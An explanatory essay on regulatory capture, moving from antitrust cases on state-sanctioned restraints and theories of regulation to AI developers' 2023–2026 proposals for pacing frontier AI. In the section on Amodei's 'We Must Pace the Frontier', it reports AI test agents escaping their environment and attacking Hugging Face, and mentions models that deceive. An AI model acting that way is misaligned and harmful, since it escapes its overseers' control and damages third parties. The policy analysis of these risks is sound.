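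A grower and packer named Brown sued. He had grown 200 tons but had promised to sell 762½ tons, and he expected to sell 3,000 tons if the programme were struck down. The Court upheld the programme. It assumed that the same arrangement would have broken the Sherman Act if the growers had made it privately. But it read the Act as a law about private persons and companies, and saw no sign that Congress meant to restrain a state carrying out its own legislature's policy. The growers' vote did not make the programme a private agreement, because the state had adopted and enforced it. However, a state could not exempt firms from the Act simply by authorising them to violate it or by declaring the violation lawful.

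Like Texas oil, the raisins went mostly to buyers outside the state, who had no vote on the policy. The Court assumed that Congress could stop a state from running such a programme, so those buyers had a remedy in principle. But the federal government had helped to design this programme and had lent it money.

This exemption protects only the actions of states, so a federal official who wants competitors to limit output needs an act of Congress, as the oil companies had learned. In a footnote to the Socony opinion, Douglas wrote that when Congress made exceptions to antitrust law, it usually required named public officials to examine and approve what the firms did. His examples included a 1937 law that let a federal commission fix coal prices and a law that put stockbrokers' associations under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

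### Asking the government for a restraint

In the early 1950s Pennsylvania's legislature passed a bill to let trucks carry heavier loads, but the governor vetoed it, and the state's truckers blamed the railroads. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961) describes a publicity campaign by 24 railroads about the damage heavy trucks did to roads, the hazards they created and their drivers' violations of the law. The railroads' public relations firm disguised much of the material as the opinions of independent citizens and civic groups.

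The trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy the truckers as competitors. He thought their campaign had taken "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it, though he did not find any particular part false. Justice Black, writing for the Supreme Court, accepted these findings and still ruled for the railroads. He held that competitors could jointly ask for a law that would restrain trade, whatever their motives. Black pointed out that people who hope to gain from a law probably provide much of the information that governments need, and that punishing them for asking would raise constitutional questions about the right to petition.

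The Court made an exception for lobbying that was a "mere sham" to conceal direct interference with a competitor's business. In 1972 it applied a related limit, holding that the right of petition did not necessarily protect companies that acted together to keep others from using courts and agencies, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry on *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited*.

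A dispute in the coal industry raised the question of how to treat lobbying that was part of a wider private deal. According to a small company, Phillips Brothers, the miners' union and the large coal operators had agreed to end overproduction by eliminating small mines. The union would accept rapid mechanisation and demand the same higher wages from every mine, including those that could not afford the machines. The union and the large operators also persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for mines selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. A jury awarded Phillips $90,000 in damages, which the law tripled.

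In U.S. Supreme Court's *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965), the justices sent the case back to the lower courts. They ruled that approaching officials was lawful even if it was part of a broader illegal scheme, so Phillips could not collect damages for the official minimum wage. But if the union had agreed with one group of employers to impose wages on another group, labour law did not protect that agreement. Judges could still admit evidence of lobbying to show what the private agreement was for. Douglas, in a separate opinion that two other justices joined, wrote that Congress could "design an oligopoly for our society, if it chooses", but business could not do so by itself. (An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers.)

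Competitors could therefore lobby together for an output limit, even though it would be a crime to agree on that limit among themselves. *Antitrust's Newest Quagmire*, an early article in the *Michigan Law Review*, warned that business planners might read Noerr and Pennington as protecting conduct that companies had previously considered too risky. The warning was reasonable, but any rule that judged lobbying by its motive would have barred the truckers' lobbying too, since they had also used front groups and stood to profit from heavier loads.

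### Active supervision

California required wine producers and wholesalers to file their prices with the state, and a wholesaler that sold for less could be fined or lose its licence. State officials charged a wholesaler called Midcal with undercutting the filed prices. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc* (1980), the justices set two conditions for treating a private restraint as state action:

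1. The state must have clearly expressed the restraint as its policy.
2. The state must actively supervise it.

California met the first condition but not the second. It enforced whatever prices the wine trade chose, but did not set them, check whether they were reasonable or monitor the market. The U.S. Supreme Court called this a "gauzy cloak" of state involvement. In *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), it found the same defect in New York's liquor pricing system.

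The next difficult question was whether a state agency run by the industry needed supervision. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. After people without dental licences began whitening teeth at lower prices, dentists complained, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to patients. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling the newcomers to stop, some warning that they were committing a crime, and the newcomers left the market.

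In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the board had no antitrust immunity. When active members of a trade control the agency that regulates it, the agency can be immune only if someone from outside the trade reviews the substance of its decisions and can veto or change them. It is not enough for a supervisor to have the power to intervene without reviewing the decisions.

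Justice Alito argued in dissent that an agency created by state law was part of the state, and that counting the dentists on a board was a crude test for capture because an industry could influence regulators in many ways. He was right that the test would miss a board of full-time officials who depended on dentists for information or hoped to work for them later. But a judge can apply it without deciding how many teeth-whiteners a state should allow.

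The Texas oil quotas would probably have easily passed the courts' test for state-backed restraints, since the legislature had authorised them and the commissioners reset them every month. Yet the same commissioners wrote the rules that encouraged unnecessary drilling. Active supervision makes officials responsible for a restraint, but their decisions may still serve the industry.

### Why governments grant restraints

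In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. He reasoned that political action takes time and money. Suppose that each year a quota costs each of 50 million households $20 and brings each of ten companies $100 million. The households lose as much in total as the companies gain, but few people will study a quota to save $20, while a company can afford a permanent office of lobbyists.

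Stigler used the oil import quotas to show why an industry might prefer a restraint to a cash subsidy. If the treasury paid oil producers a subsidy, new producers would enter to collect it, and the money would be spread among more firms. A limit on foreign oil protected the price from one important group of rivals. The official justification was national security, and in *Texas American Asphalt Corporation v. Walker* (1959) the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas traced the president's power to impose the quotas to a law on that subject. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served the same purpose and given the profit to the treasury. His argument is good evidence that money shaped the choice of quotas, though it doesn't show that the security concern was false.

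He tested his theory on state limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, an issue that railroads and truckers later fought over in Pennsylvania. Limits were higher where farmers used more trucks, and where railway journeys were longer and trucks therefore competed less with railroads. Both results suggest political influence. But limits were also higher where roads were better, as one would expect if officials were trying to protect the roads.

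Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, explained why an industry does not get everything it wants from regulation. Politicians also need consumers' votes, so they usually choose a price between the competitive one and the one a cartel would set. In the first section's example, demand is P = 100 − Q, each unit costs 10 to make and a cartel charges 55. If officials lower the price to 54, the industry's profit falls only from 2,025 to 2,024, while buyers gain 45.5, so even a regulator who cares much more about the industry than about buyers would lower the price.

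To see how far the regulator would go, suppose political support equals

profit + w × consumer surplus

where consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, and w is the political weight of a dollar to consumers relative to a dollar to the industry. Profit is (P − 10)(100 − P) and consumer surplus is (100 − P)²/2, so support is highest at

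P = (110 − 100w) / (2 − w)

With w = 0 the price is 55, the cartel price. With w = 0.5 it is 40, and with w = 1 it is 10, the cost of production. A regulated price below the cartel price therefore doesn't rule out industry influence.

Peltzman also predicted that regulation would favour producers more in slumps and consumers more in booms. Most of the earlier schemes fit the prediction about slumps, since governments introduced them when prices were falling, though German potash sales grew under their quotas. Japanese officials' warnings to cartels during the recovery after 1933 fit the prediction about booms.

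### Bootleggers, Baptists and rivals' costs

Bruce Yandle (1983), an economist who had worked on regulation in Washington, explained how a restraint can attract both sincere supporters and people who profit from it. His example in *Bootleggers and Baptists* was laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists want these laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers want to sell illegal liquor on Sundays without competition from the shops. The two groups can help pass the law without meeting or liking each other, because the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it and the bootleggers have money to spend on getting it passed.

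The Baptists may be right about drink even if bootleggers profit from the law. Yandle's idea is most useful for judging the details of a law, because the two groups agree on its general aim but want different details. The Baptists, for example, would want the police to arrest bootleggers on Sundays. In the Noerr case, road safety may have been a good reason to limit truck weights, but a safety campaigner would also have looked at level crossings, where trains hit cars.

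A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Steven Salop and David Scheffman named this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), and Oliver Williamson had applied the same reasoning to the Pennington case in 1968. Suppose a mechanised mine needs one hour of labour to produce a ton of coal and small mines need three. A wage increase of $1 an hour adds $1 a ton to the mechanised mine's costs and $3 a ton to the small mines' costs. The small mines close unless buyers still need some of their coal, in which case the price has to rise by about $3 and the mechanised mine earns $2 more on every ton.

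Fixed costs can have a similar effect. A compulsory inspection that costs every firm $1 million a year adds one cent a unit for a firm that makes 100 million units and a dollar a unit for a firm that makes a million. The large firm needs no secret agreement and doesn't have to cut its own output, so the usual signs of a cartel will be missing. Its complaints about a rule's cost are also poor evidence that the rule hurts it.

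### What would prove capture

The main objection to these theories is that regulation can help an industry and still be good for the public. In the first section's example, the most profitable limit for the firms could also be the best one for everyone, depending on how much damage each unit of output did. A critic who looked only at the profits would call the limit regulatory capture even when it was the right one.

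Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014) set out a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies that they edited. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should:

1. State what policy would serve the public, in enough detail for others to dispute it.
2. Show that the actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

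Drafts, minutes and letters are especially useful for the third step. The minutes of Japan's drafting committee are strong evidence of Mitsubishi's influence on the 1931 law, but they don't settle the first step, which is to identify the policy that would have served Japan best. In the East Texas oil field, by contrast, the waste is clear, but it is harder to show that pressure from small producers caused the per-well quotas.

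Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the public's benefit from regulation. Prorationing may have been a case of weak capture if the oil it saved was worth more than the cost of the extra wells and higher prices. The remedy for weak capture is usually to repair the rules, and for strong capture it may be to abolish them. Carpenter also describes corrosive capture, in which an industry works to weaken the rules that restrain it, so a limit can fail the public by being too loose as well as too tight.

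### Five questions about any scheme

Outsiders seldom have the evidence to prove capture while a government is still designing a limit. They can, however, check how easily an industry could bend it:

1. **Who drafts the rules?** Firms may know the industry best, but officials need enough time and staff to reject what the firms propose, which the National Recovery Administration lacked.
2. **Who measures?** Somebody has to estimate output, demand and harm. If the figures come from the firms, inspectors need access to the original records and a salary that the firms don't control.
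3. **Who is exempt?** The rules may favour existing plants or small producers, and foreign firms may escape simply because the law can't reach them.
4. **Who profits?** It matters whether firms get their quotas free or have to buy them. It also matters which firms can meet the rules most cheaply, since they may gain from rules that hurt everyone else.
5. **Who can end it?** A fixed expiry date forces supporters to make their case again. Without one, opponents have to persuade a legislature to act, and by then some firms may depend on the limit to survive.

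## AI developers ask governments for binding limits, 2023–2026

The heads of the largest AI companies began asking for government rules in 2023, but they did not ask for a limit on the speed of progress until 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most powerful models. That summer Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate Judiciary Committee, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* recounts. Congress did not enact either proposal.

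For a while Anthropic favored disclosure over detailed rules, supporting state laws in California, New York and Illinois that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. By June 2026 he thought disclosure was no longer enough, mainly because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could threaten the security of banks and infrastructure.

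### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Amodei took aviation as his model. A new aircraft has to pass technical tests before it can carry passengers, and he wanted the same for the most capable AI models. Anthropic published a legislative framework alongside his essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only a developer that

- trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations, and
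- either earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the first threshold of 10^25 operations in 29 days, which is a low bar for a large company. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces a complaint that today's frontier models take about 10^27 operations and that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The second test in the June framework would still exempt most small companies. One reason to set the first threshold low is that the computation needed to train a dangerous model will probably fall. Anthropic proposed reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing the count of operations with a measure of what a model can do.

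A developer above the thresholds would have to publish a safety framework, hire an independent evaluator, issue a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Quartz reported that the fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

Under the central duty, a qualified outside body would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. This body could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and to add safeguards against political favouritism.

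The framework dealt mainly with releasing models and would have left developers free to build them as fast as they liked. It was written for Congress, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed any federal law that overrode state laws unless that federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

### The employees' letter and OpenAI's request

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request was for the means to slow down, so a government could grant it without slowing anyone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, first build systems above a given capability level.

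By August, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026). On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported that month in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three days later Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he believed had drastically sped up AI progress since about that summer. The second is an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and hundreds of them joined the attack.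 The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer would give outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to this step at once and named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator.
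2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, because competitors can't lawfully agree to it by themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

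The first step makes the other two possible. If two developers promise to slow down but neither can observe the other's work, each has to worry that its rival is secretly continuing as before.

Amodei also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that developers would have nothing useful to do with the time. He thought this objection was correct in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out an attack, so researchers could learn little about those dangers from them. Current models do misbehave in these ways. He argued that studying them for an extra year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. No one knows how much it would reduce the risk or whether a year would be enough.

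China's foreign ministry did not welcome the idea. Its spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to a passage that Hot Air quotes.

### The antitrust waiver

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes Amodei's request as a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes it as a narrow waiver concerning safety measures. Amodei's own wording was looser, and Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as writing that it would be helpful for the government "to mediate or at least enable these discussions".

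A government could mediate an agreement to slow down without making it legal. Under the Socony-Vacuum ruling, having an official chair the talks would not be enough, so a reliable antitrust waiver would need an act of Congress. Holland & Knight say that an existing exemption, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which treats joint research ventures more leniently, gives only partial protection. They also list risks outside antitrust law, including directors' duties to shareholders, the exposure of trade secrets, and private lawsuits. A waiver limited to antitrust would presumably leave those risks in place.

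Anthropic could invite evaluators in without asking its competitors, so that part of the plan needs no waiver. Companies also wouldn't need one if a law set the pace directly, because each would be obeying the government rather than keeping an agreement with its rivals. In the September essay, Amodei called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative. The waiver was a way to start before Congress passed such a law, or to manage without one.

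### Who supported what

Miller reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, which makes their support sound more definite than it was. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither statement endorsed the whole plan. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* lists Hassabis among those who posted their agreement. None of this shows that OpenAI, Google or xAI wanted the waiver, although a company that favours joint limits would probably need one.

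Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed one of its own models for safety reasons, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Some smaller technology companies, lawmakers and regulators questioned the waiver. According to PYMNTS, they worried that it could strengthen the largest developers. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel. A small developer has reason to worry about private talks between its largest competitors, even if the talks begin with safety. But it might not object to binding rules that apply only above a high threshold, so we can't infer much about its view of the June framework from its opposition to the waiver.

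### The White House accord

Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns, telling reporters that people were raising things "that won't happen" and that "whoever wins with AI wins". But ARI wrote in August that his administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. If this is right, developers already faced a limit with no published standard, rather like the administrative guidance of Japanese ministries. A law might have made that limit more predictable as well as stricter.

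On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An external auditor could provide much less scrutiny than an embedded evaluator, since an auditor may visit only occasionally and see only what the company prepares. The accord publicly committed Meta and xAI to some outside scrutiny, but it did not permit any company to agree with its competitors on a slower pace.

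### Five principles for a law

Amodei published Part 2 on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He now concentrated on legislation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* and Hot Air give similar summaries of his five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
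2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test the models. The government could block training and internal use as well as release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them. They could be government staff or work for licensed private organisations.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it used a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. The agency in charge could lengthen the wait.
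5. **Pacing the frontier.** The agency would set thresholds of capability, each with its own safety and security requirements. It could block a model that crossed a threshold if the developer had not met them.

The second principle lets the government stop a model only if officials find that it is too dangerous. Under the fifth, they can stop a model because its safeguards are too weak for its abilities, even if they can't point to an imminent danger. The fifth principle therefore shifts much of the burden of proof to the developer.

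Amodei preferred blocking to a cap on training computation. A cap would hold all developers back equally, whereas blocking would let a developer that met the safety requirements early go ahead. The disadvantage of blocking is that somebody has to measure capability, which is far harder than counting operations. A developer also can't make a model look less capable by disputing how many operations its training took.

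### How the waiting period would work

Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A simple calculation shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the help of the current one, and a newly trained model makes the work s times faster. If the developer has to wait w days before using the new model, the next one takes

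w + (120 − w) / s

days. For a new model that speeds up the work by half (s = 1.5) and one that makes it ten times faster (s = 10), the results are:

| Wait | Days to the next model, s = 1.5 | Days to the next model, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 12 |
| 14 days | 85 | 25 |
| 60 days | 100 | 66 |
| 90 days | 110 | 93 |

A 60-day wait adds 20 days in the first case, so the developer still finishes faster than it would have without the new model. In the second case it adds 54 days and prevents a new generation from arriving every two weeks. The rule therefore slows developers relatively little while AI gives them modest help, and much more if self-improvement accelerates sharply. It also doesn't require competitors to negotiate quotas.

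The rule would be hard to define, though. It covers models that are "significantly" more capable, so a developer might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps, unless officials compared each model with the last one that had been subject to the wait. Amodei would probably also allow exceptions for safety and security research. Someone would have to decide which experiments qualified, which would be hard because work that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too. Embedded evaluators would be best placed to notice abuse.

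### What Anthropic did on its own

Anthropic adopted an experimental version of the rule, with a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wanted in law. If a new model speeds up the work by half, the numbers above imply that a 14-day wait would delay the model after it by about five days. But Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and a company that waits 90 days while its rivals wait none has reason to fear falling behind.

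The company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no security incident had prompted it.

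Critics suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and then presented the delay as a matter of principle. Outsiders can't rule this out, but the company says it moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If those figures are accurate, Anthropic gave up some capabilities work during the delay and used the time to make its systems more secure.

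METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. In November it reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. An outside evaluator can therefore produce the kind of figure a regulator would need to limit the speed of AI development.

Evaluators may get less access than Amodei first promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but concluded that neither company was giving evaluators the same access as an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that compulsory risk reports would achieve much by themselves, since an unwilling company could comply with the wording and leave out what mattered. He wanted Amodei to explain how the tests would be enforced.

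### State law and liability

Amodei wanted a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening liability. A developer that had followed every rule could still have to pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, however, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an earlier, leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. It was a variation on another bill, the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. It would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that it also seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a model.

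Amodei replied to Calvin at length, citing costly decisions such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. These are evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for its stated aims, but they don't establish what it wants from Congress. A draft bill is usually a better guide to that than an essay, but Part 2 came later and may reflect a change of position. The next text that Anthropic's lobbyists give a legislator should make its position clearer.

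### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Part 2. The proposal, by Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would focus on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

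OpenAI said it often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. As an example, it said that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that this pause came at "a real competitive cost". Shared standards would reduce this disadvantage for cautious companies.

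Anthropic wants the law to set limits, while OpenAI's proposal relies on an agreement among developers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI gave governments no specific role and didn't explain who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. Such an agreement would also face the antitrust problem that Amodei had raised in September. The proposal is weaker than the mandatory national rules OpenAI had called for eleven weeks earlier, though the company may see the two as complementary.

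OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better. Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure of capability.

But developers cut text into pieces in different ways, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of one in sixteen. A model that treats the word as a single piece has a perplexity of 16 on it. A model that splits it into two pieces, with a probability of one in four for each, has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction was no better. A regulator would have to correct for this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't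 reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act divides developers into tiers. A company that trains a model above the compute threshold would have to disclose its safety practices and report incidents from the first day, whatever its revenue. The roughly five companies in the top tier would also need a licensed independent body to assess them continuously. The bill would cover smaller developers than Anthropic's June framework, which would have covered a developer with no revenue only once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

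Amodei also supports three chip bills, MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security, as a way to slow or restrain China while American developers take more care. The bills would put pressure on Chinese developers, whom an American speed limit could not bind.

Other legislators want much more than pacing. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September that would create a cabinet-level agency to police AI. He and Representative Greg Casar also want to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar responded to Part 2 by writing that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects even a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

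Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. The new Congress will therefore have to choose between limits the developers designed for themselves and a ban, which none of them has requested.

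## How far the AI proposals follow the pattern, and where capture could enter

Like Japan's carbide makers in the 1930s and the largest oil firms in East Texas, the leading AI developers say they can't hold back alone and want the state to bind firms that won't join them. Most of the details differ, though.

| Task | Earlier schemes | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the limit | Barrels, tonnes, sales or machine hours | Use of a new model to build the next one, and training or release without adequate safeguards |
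| Who sets it | Officials, or trade associations under the American industry codes | A federal agency in Amodei's plan, the developers in OpenAI's |
| How firms share it | By wells, acreage, plants or past output | Each developer faces the same wait and the same thresholds |
| Who finds breaches | Inspectors, often working from the firms' own figures | Embedded evaluators, licensed testers and incident reports |
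| Penalties | Fines, loss of the Blue Eagle, bans on shipping hot oil | Fines that rise with worldwide revenue, and orders that block a model |
| Outsiders | The law often bound them at home, and some schemes limited imports | Small developers are exempt, and chip controls slow Chinese ones |
| How it ends | Expiry dates, which governments often extended, or demand outgrowing the limit | A yearly review of the thresholds, but no expiry date in Anthropic's June framework |

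### A limit without shares

Dividing a total among firms caused much of the trouble in the earlier schemes. Oil producers drilled unneeded wells and potash owners sank unneeded shafts because each one brought a larger share. A waiting period doesn't divide a total, so firms have no shares to compete for. A developer that builds a second data centre still waits 60 days, and building it doesn't lengthen its rivals' waits.

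A developer could also sell as much as it liked of its existing models during the wait. Customers would instead lose out because better models would arrive later. Firms can profit from slower improvement too. The American Conservative argues that pacing would let loss-making developers cut spending without fearing that a more aggressive rival would overtake them.

In an invented example, a developer earns $18 billion a year before research costs and spends $20 billion on research. If it alone cut research by a fifth, customers might leave for a better model, but if every rival made the same cut, the developer could turn a $2 billion loss into a $2 billion profit.

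Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei published his second essay. The rise fits the argument, but one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, and investors may have liked the safety work.

### Leaders, followers and China

Many earlier limits protected established firms from newcomers. The American steel code banned new furnaces, and the pencil makers wanted to give new plants no quota. In a post on X in August, Amodei claimed his company's approach would do the reverse. He wrote that slowing the very best models without constraining developers that are catching up "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

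The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose a leader is 120 days ahead of a smaller rival, and each takes 80 days to produce a new model. A 60-day wait that applies only to the leader might raise its time per model to 100 days. Its lead would then shrink by 20 days with each model and disappear after six. By then the rival would also be at the frontier and would have to wait too.

This works only if the law defines the frontier by what the best models can do. A fixed threshold, especially one as low as the 10^25 operations in Anthropic's June framework, could also apply to the rival. Both companies would then wait, and the leader would keep its lead. So Amodei's claim is weaker for companies close behind Anthropic than for small ones that pose little threat to it.

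The same loss of time is less welcome when the rival is in China, where no American law can make it wait. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the leader lost 20 days per model, a six-month lead would last for about nine models. If new models made the work ten times faster, a 60-day wait would set the leader back about 54 days per model, and it would lose its lead by the fourth. The wait would therefore set the leader back most when new models greatly speed up the work, which is the situation it is meant for.

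Amodei's answer is to slow China by other means. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres. American oil producers needed import quotas for a similar reason, since limiting their own output only made room for foreign oil. Chip controls also shield American developers from competition.

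Export bans on chips may not be enough. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, this ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence of accidents with China could do more than another export ban. But the model has only four parameters, and one of them, the cost of losing control, is what people disagree about.

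Amodei supports testing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as they get close to the frontier. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Testing would therefore have to be stricter before an open-weight model's release. This may be justified on safety grounds, but it would also burden the companies whose free models compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Townhall names Meta as the most exposed.

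### Counting progress

Inspectors could count barrels of oil, yet East Texas producers still hid tens of thousands of them a day. Progress in AI is harder to measure. The New Indian Express compares the problem with arms control. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the American-Soviet agreement that capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

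Embedded evaluators could solve much of this problem in countries that admit them. The American Conservative argues that they would act as a cartel's inspectors. It says that railway cartels once lobbied for published rates because these exposed any member that secretly gave discounts, and that opening developers' books to outsiders would work the same way.

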